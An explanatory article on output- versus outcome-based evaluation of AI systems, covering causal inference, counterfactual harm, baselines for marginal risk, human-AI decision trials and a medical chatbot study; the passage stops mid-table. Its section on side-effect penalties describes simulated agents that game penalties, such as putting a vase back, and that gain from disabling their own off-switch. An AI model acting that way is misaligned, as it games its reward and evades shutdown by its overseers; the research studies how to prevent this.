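# Outcome-Based and Output-Based Evaluation of AI Systems: Measuring Real-World Impact

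## Outputs, outcomes and impacts: the basic distinction

Evaluators can judge an artificial intelligence (AI) system by its outputs or by its outcomes, and a system can do well by one standard and badly by the other. Output-based evaluation judges what the system produces, such as an answer, a score, a recommendation or a command to another program, usually in a controlled test. Outcome-based evaluation measures the changes that using the system causes in the world, including effects on people and institutions, compared with what would have happened otherwise.

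Suppose a school gives its 14-year-olds a tutoring chatbot for algebra. A pupil types 3x + 7 = 22 and asks for help. The chatbot tells her to subtract 7 from both sides and then divide by 3, which gives x = 5. This reply is the system's output, and a teacher can mark it correct without knowing anything about the pupil.

The output doesn't determine how she uses it. She might read the steps and try the next equation on her own, or just copy "x = 5" into her homework. If she can solve a similar equation three weeks later without the chatbot, and could not have done so without its earlier help, the chatbot has produced an outcome. Over a few years, the effects may spread. For example, the school might replace routine homework with group work in class. That would be an impact, and it would also affect pupils who have never used the chatbot.

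Outputs do not always lead to the expected outcomes, or outcomes to the expected impacts. A pupil who only copies a correct reply learns little, and a wrong reply may do no harm if she spots the mistake. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026), a paper on the FRAME testing programme, similarly argues that the real effect of hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact, depends on whether people notice, believe, correct or share them.

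### Where the vocabulary comes from

The terms "output", "outcome" and "impact" come from programme evaluation, the field that studies whether charities, public services and aid projects achieve what they set out to do. One of its standard tools is the logic model, a diagram of how a programme's planners expect it to work. The W.K. Kellogg Foundation's *Logic Model Development Guide* (2004) draws it as five boxes. Inputs are the money, staff and other resources. Activities are what the programme does with them. Outputs are the direct products of those activities, such as the services the programme delivers. Outcomes are changes in the participants' behaviour, knowledge, skills, status or level of functioning. Impact is the change, intended or not, in organisations, communities or systems.

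The guide gives the example of a family flying from South Carolina to Iowa to see relatives. The tickets are an output, an enjoyable holiday is the outcome, and continued good relations within the family are the impact. The output does not guarantee the outcome, because the family can have all their tickets and still not enjoy the holiday.

The boxes form a chain of "if ... then" statements, read from left to right. If the programme delivers its services, then participants will benefit in certain ways; if they benefit, then organisations or communities may change. Each "then" is a testable assumption. The W.K. Kellogg Foundation also gives rough timescales: one to three years for short-term outcomes, four to six for longer-term outcomes and seven to ten for impact, which often occurs after the funding has ended.

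Medicine developed a similar distinction independently. Avedis Donabedian (2005), in *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care*, first published in 1966, sorted the ways of judging medical care by what the assessor examines. Structure is the setting, including facilities, equipment, staff qualifications and how the hospital is organised. Process is the care itself, for example whether the doctor took a complete history, ordered suitable tests and had good grounds for the diagnosis. Outcome is what happened to the patient, in terms of recovery, restored function or survival. *Whatever can go wrong, need not go wrong*, a paper on quality in epidemiology, defines outcomes in this scheme as changes in individuals and populations "that can be attributed to health care". Because this definition requires a causal link, a recovery that would have happened anyway is not an outcome of the treatment.

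Donabedian called outcomes the "ultimate validators" of medical care, but he also listed reasons for caution, most of which also apply to AI. Many things besides treatment affect whether a patient recovers. Some results take decades to appear. A death rate does not show which part of the care went wrong. Choosing an outcome also requires judging what is good for whom. He cites a finding that fixing a dislocated hip in a set position, which doctors considered good medicine for white patients, could cripple Navajo patients, who spent much of their time seated on the floor or in the saddle. He considered judgements of process less final, but possibly more relevant to whether a doctor practises properly. He also didn't see a sharp line between means and ends. He described an "unbroken chain" in which each end, including health, is a means to a further end.

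### How the distinction entered AI evaluation

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh et al., 2023), from Google DeepMind, proposed an influential version of this distinction for AI. It evaluates safety at three layers, each of which adds context. The capability layer covers the AI system and its technical parts. The human interaction layer covers the people who use the system or see its output. The systemic impact layer covers the society, economy and natural environment around them.

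Their worked example is misinformation. Evaluators at the capability layer can measure how often a system produces false statements. Whether those statements mislead anyone depends on who reads them, in what setting, and whether the application clearly labels synthetic content, so evaluators have to study people using the system. Damage to public knowledge or to trust in the media also depends on social norms and on whether fact-checkers and other authoritative institutions exist. Weidinger and colleagues gathered the safety evaluations they knew of up to October 2023 and found that most were at the capability layer and few were at the other two.

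These layers match the chain from output to impact only loosely, because they sort evaluations by the thing under study. The capability layer includes the training data, which comes before the output. The human interaction layer covers both whether the pupil can use the chatbot and how it affects her, which are use and outcome in the algebra example. Weidinger and colleagues describe the boundaries between the layers as gradual.

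*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026), a Digital Trust Council paper that argues for independent certification, defines outputs as properties of a model or system in controlled settings. These include benchmark scores, refusal rates (how often a system declines a request), fairness metrics and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. It defines outcomes as the real-world effects of deployment on people, institutions and environments over time. The paper criticizes current practice for measuring outputs almost everywhere, and points out that a system can pass its tests and still bring no benefit once people work with it. *CIRCLE* (2026) calls a model's immediate outputs primary effects, and the effects of those outputs in everyday life secondary effects. In *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026), auditors who have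 spent a decade examining deployed systems write that "a system is not yet an impact". They have found that the most informative measure is what happened to the people whom a system scored, flagged or advised.

### The same words for different things

Organisations agree on the general idea but define the terms differently. The W.K. Kellogg Foundation would call the pupil's new skill in solving equations an outcome. The OECD's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024) counts changes in knowledge, skills or abilities as outputs if the programme's activities produced them, on the grounds that outputs lie within the control of the team that runs the programme. It keeps "outcomes" for the short-term and medium-term effects of outputs, often changes in how institutions and people behave, so the school's new way of teaching might be an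 outcome and not yet an impact. The OECD's reasoning fits a training course better than a chatbot, because a developer has a good deal of control over what the chatbot writes but very little over whether a pupil learns from it.

Software engineers use the words in yet another way. Engineering guidance from the AI developer Anthropic on testing agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by operating other software) defines the outcome as the final state of the test environment. If an agent reports that it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. This is a useful check on the agent's own report, but it does not measure any effect on real travellers.

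"Impact" is used just as loosely. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested ten leading language models in 48,540 conversations. In each conversation, one language model played a teenage or adult user for six turns, and another judged the replies. On learning, for instance, a model scores well for guiding a student towards her own solution and badly for doing the task for her. The models showed desirable behaviour in 68.7% of evaluations and avoided harmful behaviour in 53.1%. Because the users were simulated, these figures measure how the models behaved and not whether anyone learned. ImpactBench is therefore a test of outputs, although its designers chose the behaviours from research on what helps and harms people. They accept that researchers must eventually relate such behaviours to validated human outcomes.

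From here on, an *output* is whatever the AI system produces, including the actions it takes. The *end state* is the condition of the test environment once an agent has finished, such as the reservation in the database. An *outcome* is a change that the use of the system causes in people, institutions or the environment, such as a gain in a pupil's skill. *Impact* covers longer-term or wider outcomes, including unintended ones and those for people who never used the system. A *process measure* describes how people did the work between output and outcome, such as how many hints the pupil asked for before she answered, or how good a doctor's notes were.

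### Reading the evidence

Even with the words settled, there is more than one way to measure what the pupil gained. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) defines the utility of an AI system as a change in what a person is able to do:

U = C_after − C_before

C is a list of indicators, such as the quality of the person's decisions, how much she retains, and whether she can apply it to new problems. The evaluator also has to choose a baseline, and the result depends on that choice. Suppose a pupil solves four equations out of ten in September. In December she solves nine with the chatbot and five without it. If the baseline is her unaided December score, the chatbot lets her solve four more equations, but only while she is using it. If it is her September score, she has gained one equation that she can solve by herself.

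The chatbot may not have caused even the one, since she also had three months of ordinary lessons. To find out, researchers need a *comparison group* of similar pupils without the chatbot, whose progress is used to estimate what would have happened anyway. If pupils choose whether to use it, the keener ones may sign up, and they might have improved faster regardless. *Randomisation* avoids this problem by assigning the chatbot to pupils by chance. With enough pupils, the groups will then be alike on average in everything else at the start, including things nobody thought to measure.

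Suppose 400 pupils take part, half of them using the chatbot, and all of them sit a test without it at the end of term. In the chatbot group 120 of 200 pupils pass (60%), compared with 100 of 200 (50%) in the comparison group. The estimated effect is 10 percentage points, but a different draw of pupils would have given a somewhat different figure. A *confidence interval* expresses this uncertainty as a range, which here runs from roughly 0.3 to 20 percentage points at the usual 95% level. If researchers repeated the trial many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. The result is therefore compatible with both a large benefit and almost none. Using four times as many pupils would halve the width of the range.

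Some studies report an *odds ratio* instead. The odds of passing are the number of passes divided by the number of failures. They were 120 to 80, or 1.5, with the chatbot and 100 to 100, or 1, without it. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 1.5, where 1 would mean no difference. The pass rate was one fifth higher with the chatbot (60%) than without it (50%), but an odds ratio of 1.5 is easy to misread as "50% more likely to pass".

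The school presumably wants pupils who can still use algebra years later. The end-of-term test score is a *proxy* for that outcome, an easily measured quantity used in its place. Medical researchers call this a surrogate endpoint; for example, they can measure blood pressure in place of strokes. The OECD cautions that an indicator is "always approximate only" and needs interpretation even when evaluators have assessed it accurately.

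*Construct validity* is the degree to which a measure captures what its designers want to measure. If the test repeats the exact format of the chatbot's exercises, a good score may reflect familiarity with the format more than a grasp of algebra. Some AI benchmarks never specify what real-world concept their scores are supposed to capture, according to *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026). Archiwaranguprok and colleagues cite a review of 445 benchmarks in which 21.7% did not define the phenomenon they claimed to measure, and only 16.0% came with any statistical testing of the benchmark's own properties.

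*External validity* is the degree to which a finding holds for other people, settings, tasks and versions of the system. A result for 14-year-olds learning algebra may not apply to younger children, history lessons or a school with fewer teachers. Version changes are a particular problem with AI because the developer may have replaced the model before the researchers publish.

### Speed, cost and timing

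Output tests dominate because they are easier to run than outcome studies and can be done before release. A developer can run thousands of questions overnight and repeat them after every change to the model, before anyone outside the company has used the system. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues could compare ten models without recruiting any pupils. A trial of the algebra chatbot needs willing schools, parents' consent, at least a term of waiting, and a group of pupils who don't use the chatbot. Before release there may be no outcome to measure. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that a system's direct impacts may remain unknown until after deployment, and that until then evaluators must rely on forecasts and experience with comparable technologies.

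Evidence on outcomes does not always cost more than evidence on outputs. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* argues that outcome evidence makes accountability affordable in countries with few resources, because an auditor who studies what happened to people mostly does not need access to a model's weights, the internal numbers set during training. But the paper acknowledges that hardly anyone has the data. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), a paper on outside bodies that would check AI systems, also reports significant gaps in what researchers know about how people use AI in particular settings and what follows over time. A head teacher deciding whether to renew the chatbot's licence wants to know whether her pupils have got better at algebra, which requires testing the pupils.

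## What makes a change in the world an outcome of an AI system

A head teacher who credits a chatbot with her pupils' progress is comparing the term they had with a term they never had. Statisticians write a pupil's test result with the chatbot as Y(1) and her result without it as Y(0), and call the two her *potential outcomes*. The effect of the chatbot on her is the difference:

effect on one person = Y(1) − Y(0)

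Let Y be 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The effect is 1 for a pupil who passes only because of the chatbot, −1 for one who fails only because of it, and 0 for one whose result would be the same with or without it.

Nobody observes this difference, because each pupil lives through only one of the two terms. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the fundamental problem of causal inference. A textbook section, *Problem of causal inference*, gives the example of Joyce, a patient who would live four more years with the standard treatment but only one with a new operation. If she has the standard treatment, her doctors see her live the four years but never learn that she would have lived only one after the operation.

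The average effect is easier to find, because the mean of the differences equals the difference between the means:

average effect = mean of [Y(1) − Y(0)] = mean of Y(1) − mean of Y(0)

Researchers can estimate the two means on the right from different pupils if the chatbot was assigned at random. In the trial of 400 pupils, the estimate was 10 percentage points. That could mean 10% of pupils gained and none lost, or that 30% gained and 20% lost.

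### Equal averages, unequal harm

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) gives a medical example in which this matters a great deal, adapted here to AI advice. Of 100 patients with a disease, 50 would recover without treatment. Two AI systems, A and B, recommend different treatments, and doctors follow whichever system they have. With either system, 80 patients recover.

| | Saved by the advice | Killed by the advice | Same result either way | Total who recover |
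|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice A | 30 | 0 | 70 | 80 |
| Advice B | 40 | 10 | 50 | 80 |

The average effect is 0.3 for both, but B kills ten people who would have lived. Richens and colleagues define the harm of an action as the expected loss to people who would have done better under a stated default action, here no treatment. Benefit is the expected gain to people who would have done worse under the default. They prove that the average effect always equals expected benefit minus expected harm, which is 0.3 − 0 for A and 0.4 − 0.1 for B. Training a system only to maximise the average therefore does not favour A over B. They propose subtracting an extra penalty, equal to the harm multiplied by a chosen weight. With a weight of 1, A scores 0.8 and B scores 0.7.

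In a statistical model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, a dose slightly below the most effective one cut the expected harm by 90% and reduced the benefit to symptoms by only 2%. The 90% figure depends on the model's assumptions about how the same patient would respond to different doses, which no trial can check directly.

Nor could a randomised trial tell A from B. Suppose the trial is so large that chance hardly matters, and it finds 50% recovery without the advice and 80% with it. Anyone whom the advice kills must belong to the 50% who recover without it and also to the 20% who die with it. The share harmed therefore cannot exceed the smaller of these two figures, and it could be zero:

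0 ≤ share harmed ≤ min(50%, 20%) = 20%

Knowing more about the patients can narrow this range, though recruiting more of them doesn't. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) showed how to calculate the limits separately for each kind of patient and then average them, and proved that this gives the tightest range the data allow. Say half the patients are mild cases, of whom 90% recover without the advice and 100% with it. The advice can't have killed any of them. Among the severe cases, 10% recover without it and 60% with it, so it harms at most 10% of them. The overall recovery rates are still 50% and 80%, but the upper limit on harm falls from 20% to 5%, which rules out B.

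Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, object that counting the people harmed can rank treatments in a circle. They invent three options for latent tuberculosis and number the possible results from 1 (death within a year) to 6 (a full cure without side effects):

- With no treatment, one patient in six dies (1) and the rest keep the latent infection (4).
- With strong antibiotics, half develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (2) and half recover with side effects (5).
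- With weak antibiotics, five in six develop a less resistant form (3) and one in six recovers fully (6).

At least half the patients do better on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. But at least two thirds do worse on weak antibiotics than on no treatment. A doctor who switches whenever at least as many patients gain as lose would move from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, even though weak antibiotics fail that test when compared with no treatment. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare average utility, which is 3.5 for all three options.

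But A and B also tie on average utility, which was the original problem. The circle also depends on changing the baseline at each step and ignoring how much each patient gains or loses. Richens and colleagues weigh each loss by its size and can hold the default fixed, so every option gets a single score and no circle can arise. A more serious difficulty is that this score cannot be calculated from trial data alone. *Trust Me, I'm a Doctor?* (2026) suggests interpreting the upper limit without making claims about individual patients, as the most that a perfectly informed doctor could gain over treating everybody. In the example, treating everybody saves 80 patients, and a doctor who knew exactly whom to leave alone could save at most 20 more.

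### Harm that would have happened anyway

Comparing what happened with what would otherwise have happened can miss a harm that something else would have caused anyway. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, imagine a military drone that mistakenly bombs a refugee camp just before rebels would have killed everyone in it. The refugees would have died anyway, so Y(1) − Y(0) is zero, but it still seems obvious that the drone harmed them. Philosophers call this problem *pre-emption*.

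Beckers and colleagues answer it with a different test of causation. They hold fixed that the rebels never attacked and ask what would have happened without the bomb. The refugees would have lived, so the bomb caused their deaths. To count as harm, the result must also fall below a default level of well-being, which distinguishes harming people from failing to help them. Withholding a tip from a waiter is a harm in the United States, where he can expect one, but not in countries where he can't.

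Richens and colleagues reach the same conclusion another way. In their example, a thief robs a man moments before a second thief would have. Their method includes the direct effect of the robbery on the victim and leaves out its effect on the second thief.

Each side raises a reasonable objection to the other. Beckers and colleagues point out that letting an analyst choose which causal paths to count gives her a lot of freedom to get the answer she wants. Richens and colleagues reply with the example of a drowning soldier. His officer doesn't try to rescue him, and a sniper shoots him. If the officer had tried, a second sniper would have shot the soldier. Under Beckers and colleagues' definition, the officer harmed the soldier, even though he could not have saved him.

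There may be no single notion of harm that fits every case. For evaluating a system, the simple difference in outcomes is usually the right quantity, since a hospital choosing between products wants to know how many patients will survive under each. Pre-emption matters when someone has to assign responsibility for a particular death, and liability law has its own tests for that.

### Choosing the baseline, the time horizon and the people

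The second threat can be another AI system. Suppose a chatbot writes a convincing script for a fraudster, and three rival chatbots would have done the same. The chatbot helped him compared with a world without AI, but it made no difference compared with a world in which only that chatbot is missing.

Beneficial effects depend on the baseline in the same way. If 72 patients in 100 recover with the hospital's old scoring tool and 79 with a rival AI system, then advice A adds 30 recoveries per 100 patients compared with no advice, 8 compared with the old tool and 1 compared with the rival. All three figures are correct, but the 8 is the relevant one for a hospital that already has the old tool.

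People can also disagree about the baseline after the event. Beckers and colleagues describe a hospital whose software reads brain scans more accurately than doctors do overall. The software misses one patient's operable tumour, and he dies. His family compares the software's reading with what a doctor would probably have found. The hospital replies that using the software was the best policy, and that the outcome can fairly be compared only with others possible under that policy.

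The choice of baseline affects what AI developers release. Many developers assess *marginal risk*, the risk that a model adds to some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that their baselines differ. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes that it is often unclear whether the baseline should include existing AI systems and, if so, whether it should include the company's own systems or only its competitors'. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's safety framework lets the company justify a deployment by its marginal risk relative to competitors, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

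A baseline of existing models rises with every release. If each of ten releases adds five successful cyberattacks a year to the previous total, each comparison shows an increase of only five, even though the total has risen by fifty. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that risk could grow exponentially in this way. A baseline fixed at one date would at least make the growth visible.

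The time horizon can reverse a conclusion. In the tuberculosis example, both antibiotics prevent every death in the first year, and a trial that counted only those deaths would call them a triumph. Half the patients on the strong drugs and five sixths of those on the weak ones would meanwhile have developed resistant infections, which are more likely to kill them later. (With a tool that people use every day, researchers also have to say whether they mean the effect of one session or of a year's use.)

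An evaluation also has to settle whose outcomes to count. The notation Y(1) − Y(0) assumes that one person's result doesn't depend on who else uses the system, which is often false. In a hypothetical case, 100 equally qualified people apply for 10 jobs, 50 of them with AI-written applications. The AI users get 7 jobs and the others get 3, so the measured effect is 14% minus 6%, or 8 percentage points. Without the AI, each group would get 5 jobs on average. The users' two extra jobs came from the other applicants, and giving the AI to all 100 would not create any more jobs.

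### When a person acts on the advice

Many AI systems only advise, and as *AI Fairness in Practice* (2024) points out, a clinician may or may not follow the output. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, build this step into the notation. Let Z be 1 if a judge sees the AI's recommendation and 0 if she doesn't. Her decision is D(Z), and what happens afterwards is Y(D(Z)). The effect of the advice in one case is

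Y(D(1)) − Y(D(0))

If the judge would make the same decision with or without the advice, the advice has no effect, however accurate it is. This assumes that the advice affects people only through the decision. An arrestee who learned that an algorithm had rated him dangerous might behave differently for that reason alone.

Their own trial tested the Public Safety Assessment at bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. The assessment is a scoring formula based on age and criminal record, and its scores fed into a recommendation either to require cash bail or to release the person on a signature. Judges saw the recommendation in a random selection of cases. In the interim data, which cover 1,891 cases, the judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases when the judge had not seen it and in about 25% when the judge had, so seeing the recommendation changed some decisions.

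It is harder to establish whether the AI system improved judges' decisions, because when a judge demands bail, nobody finds out how that person would have behaved if released on a signature. Ben-Michael and colleagues get round this by expressing the number of people who needlessly faced bail as the number who would have behaved well if released on a signature, minus the number who were released that way and did behave well. The first number is unknown, but randomisation makes it the same on average in both groups, so it cancels when researchers compare them.

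The recommendations did not significantly change the judge's error rate. The formula on its own tended to do worse than the judge, in particular by recommending bail for more people who would not have offended. Replacing the judge with a large language model (from 2024 or earlier) also gave worse results.

A harder problem is how to divide the credit when advice does help. Suppose doctors alone find 70 tumours in 100, software alone finds 75, and doctors with the software find 85. Adding the software to the doctors finds 15 more tumours, and adding the doctors to the software finds 10 more. These gains don't add up to 85, because either could have found most of the tumours alone. The data therefore support the three totals and the differences between them, but no single share of the credit for the software.

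A good doctor and good software can do worse together than alone. One reason, analysed in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), is that people treat the AI's advice as independent evidence when it draws on the same information they used. If a doctor reaches a conclusion from a patient's file and software using the same file agrees, she may become much more confident than she should be.

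### Agents that act directly

An AI agent that acts without a human in between raises a different question, namely how much of the change around it was its own doing. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from numerical rewards, have studied this in small simulated worlds. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward:

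reward − β × d(s, s′)

Here s is the current state of the world, s′ is a baseline state, d measures how far apart they are, and β sets the weight of the penalty. They compare three baselines:

- The *starting state* is the world before the agent began. In one simulation, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry diner. Eating it is an irreversible change, so the agent has an incentive to take the sushi away from him.
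- The *inaction* baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. In another simulation, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it breaks. Since the vase breaks in the inaction world, the agent can collect the reward and then reduce its penalty by putting the vase back.
- The *stepwise inaction* baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action. This removes both incentives, but it misses delayed damage, such as a vase that breaks two steps after the agent puts it on a belt. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate both worlds forward and compare what follows.

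For the distance d, they propose *relative reachability*, the average loss in the agent's ability to reach each possible state x:

d = average over x of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

In the simplest version, R is 1 if the agent can reach x and 0 if it can't. If the agent could reach all ten of a world's states from the baseline but can reach only six from the current state, the penalty is 0.4. Breaking a hundred vases makes more states unreachable than breaking one, so the penalty is larger.

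Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, look at goals instead of states. In the form that Krakovna and colleagues use for comparison, the distance is

d = average over goals r of |V_r(s′) − V_r(s)|

where V_r is the most reward the agent could still obtain for goal r. The bars mean that gains count as well as losses. An agent that disables its own off-switch becomes better able to achieve almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not deter it. Five randomly generated goals were enough in their simulations to discourage side effects. The version that learned without a model of its environment still failed the off-switch test, because the shutdown came too late for a one-step comparison to register it.

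*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) got good results in larger simulations with a single random goal. But *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) gives three reasons why the original method is hard to apply in practice. The method requires working out the best achievable result for every extra goal, it has no principled way to set the penalty's weight, and it gives no guarantee about how often the agent will break a safety limit.

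These measures can also miss outcomes because they describe what the agent can still do, and deleting someone's only family photographs may barely affect that. Newer work on language-model agents mostly checks for harmful changes to files and records. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) adds that reading something can also be an irreversible side effect if it removes an option the agent later needs.

### Outcomes for an institution

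Organisations have outcomes too, and these can change even if individual decisions stay as accurate as before. For a benefits office that adopts AI to screen claims, an evaluator could compare the following with and without the system:

| Outcome | What to compare |
|---|---|
| Errors and their correction | Wrong decisions, and how many of them the office later puts right |
| Workload | Hours per claim, including time spent checking the AI |
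| Staff skill | Accuracy of staff on claims they handle without the AI |
| Who decides | How often staff overrule the AI, and whether they have the authority and time to do so |
| Access to appeal | Whether refused claimants get reasons, and how many manage to appeal |

An AI system can reduce errors while making the remaining ones harder to correct. Suppose the office makes 500 wrong decisions a year, and appeals correct 300 of them. With the AI it makes 400, but the refusal letters no longer give reasons that claimants could dispute, and appeals correct 100. The error rate has fallen by a fifth, but the number of people left with a wrong decision has risen from 200 to 300.

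Accuracy and accountability also do not guarantee each other. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) points out that a process in which nobody is clearly responsible can produce an accurate recommendation, and that a well-documented approval can rest on poor evidence.

### Good decisions that end badly

A general objection to judging decisions by outcomes is that outcomes depend partly on luck. A surgeon may rightly recommend an operation that kills 2% of patients and gives the rest five more years, and her patient may die. A drunk driver may get home safely. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, argues that a good outcome is not the same as a good decision, because results depend on events outside the decision-maker's control and a score based on them ignores what they knew at the time. Outcome scores could therefore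 penalise sound decisions and reward reckless ones. He accepts outcomes as a direct measure of decision quality only under strong assumptions, such as that the decision-maker has proper incentives and enough information to learn the true probabilities. *The Outcome Fallacy in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that outcomes often arrive too late to help with learning or oversight.

People are also bad at discounting luck. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey dataset of more than 2,000 people, includes a repeat of a 1988 experiment on this *outcome bias*. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated a doctor's decision to perform a heart bypass at 1.66 on average if the operation succeeded and 0.88 if the patient died. The successful operation carried an 8% risk of death and the fatal one 2%, so participants gave the higher rating to the riskier decision. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021)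 cites similar findings for gambling, business decisions and ratings of football players.

Helzner instead tests whether a system's choices are consistent with one another. He estimates how closely they follow expected utility, on a scale from 0 for random choice to infinity for always picking the best option by the system's own beliefs and values. He demonstrated the method on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both since replaced, using insurance claims and gambles on coloured balls. The method keeps luck from affecting the evaluation, but it has a serious limitation. As Helzner acknowledges, a system with false beliefs can be perfectly consistent. Such a system could still choose the wrong drug for a patient.

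Luck has less effect on a comparison of outcomes as cases accumulate. Suppose two systems give advice that leads to recovery in 80% and 75% of cases. If each advises one patient, there is a 15% chance that the worse system's patient recovers and the better system's patient dies. With 100 patients each, the typical chance error in the difference is about 6 percentage points, still larger than the true gap of 5. With 10,000 each, it is about 0.6 points, and the better system will almost certainly have the higher recovery rate. This holds only if the cases are reasonably independent. If one epidemic or software fault affects all 10,000 patients at once, they are closer to a single case.

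The objection holds for single decisions and rare disasters. A system that kills one patient in 10,000 has a 37% chance of killing nobody in its first 10,000 cases, so a clean record of that length is weak evidence that it is safe. In such cases, evaluators have to judge the decision by the evidence that was available, the alternatives the decision-maker considered, and whether she could have changed course. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* recommends assessing the quality of the justification and of the outcome separately before studying how the two are related.

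## Tests of outputs and how well they predict results with real users

An output test evaluates just the system's replies, so a high score predicts a good outcome only if people can use the replies. In a trial of medical chatbots with members of the British public, people with a chatbot made no better choices than people without one.

### How output tests work

The simplest output test is a list of questions with an answer key. MedQA, a widely used benchmark, takes multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. A program sends each question to the model, compares the chosen option with the key and reports the percentage that match. A model that scores 80% on 1,000 questions has a 95% confidence interval of about 77.5% to 82.5%. On 100 questions the interval would be 72% to 88%, too wide to tell most rival models apart.

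Someone also has to decide which answers count as correct. Medical researchers call the basis for this decision the reference standard. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) lists choosing it among several familiar problems that recur with language models, along with defining the research question and testing enough cases.

Many safety tests measure how often a model refuses requests. Testers need both dangerous requests, such as how to make a nerve agent, and harmless ones that look similar, such as which cleaning products are unsafe to mix. If they used only dangerous requests, a useless model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

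A question like "I've had chest pain since this morning, what should I do?" has many acceptable answers, so experts write a *rubric* for grading them, a list of criteria with points attached. A doctor might give 5 points for telling the user to call an ambulance and 2 for asking about other symptoms, and take off 4 for suggesting painkillers and rest. A reply that recommends an ambulance but asks nothing gets 5 of the 7 available points, or 71%. Another doctor might choose different weights, which could change which of two models scores higher.

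Experts can't read thousands of replies after every change to a model, so developers often have another language model apply the rubric. These *model graders* also make mistakes. Random mistakes mostly make differences between systems harder to detect, but a consistent bias, such as extra credit for long replies, can make the wrong system rank first, and adding more questions won't correct it. Developers can detect such a bias by having human experts grade a sample of the same replies.

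Fixed questions can't test a whole conversation, because what a user types next depends on the last reply. Some developers therefore have a language model play the user, as in ImpactBench. Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, tests its customer-service agents on simulated customers. A batch of 100 conversations takes under ten minutes, according to *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), and the tests caught failed calls to other software before they reached customers. The bank replaces tools that have side effects with stand-ins that return invented data, so the tests don't cover delays and faults in the real systems. The bank still looks at results with live customers before it decides what to deploy.

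Researchers can control all these tests much more closely than a trial with real users. Ten models can answer the same questions under the same settings, and another laboratory can repeat the test. A dangerous reply harms nobody, because no patient or customer receives it, so the tests can cover subjects such as nerve agents, for which a trial would be hard to justify.

### What developers publish

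Buyers and regulators mostly rely on the test results that developers publish with a new model. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) examined how much of this material covers effects on society. They collected 186 reports that developers published at release and 248 later sources, most of them by outside researchers, and interviewed developers about why they do or do not report on these effects.

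They looked for seven topics: bias and stereotypes, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. Developers' own reports were sparse and often superficial, and their coverage of bias and environmental impact had declined. Outside researchers covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously. But they can't fill every gap, since only the developer knows for certain where the training data came from, what the model cost or who moderated the content. Judging by the interviews, developers give such disclosures low priority unless they help sell the product or satisfy a legal requirement.

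Reuel and colleagues left out effects on people and society, such as changes in trust, inequality and employment, because these depend on how somebody deploys the model. For example, they counted measurements of bias in a model's text but not research linking that bias to discrimination. Some of their seven topics concern real effects, such as carbon emissions, but these come from building and running the model rather than from its replies to users. A developer could therefore report fully on all seven without giving any evidence that users are better off.

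### Losing the right answer on the way to the user

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested the same large language models (LLMs) alone, on exam questions, with simulated users and with real people.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios in which someone at home has to decide whether to seek medical care. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Others involve gallstones, pneumonia, anaemia and the common cold. For each scenario, the doctors agreed on the best of five options: self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed conditions that might explain the symptoms, and the researchers combined these lists into a reference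 standard.

Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK took part online. The researchers randomly assigned them to use OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, or to a control group that could use any source they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, most often the National Health Service (NHS) website. Each participant worked through one or two scenarios, choosing a course of action and naming the medical conditions that led them to choose it. Each group gave 600 responses.

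The table shows the share of cases that included at least one relevant condition at each step from the model to the participant.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

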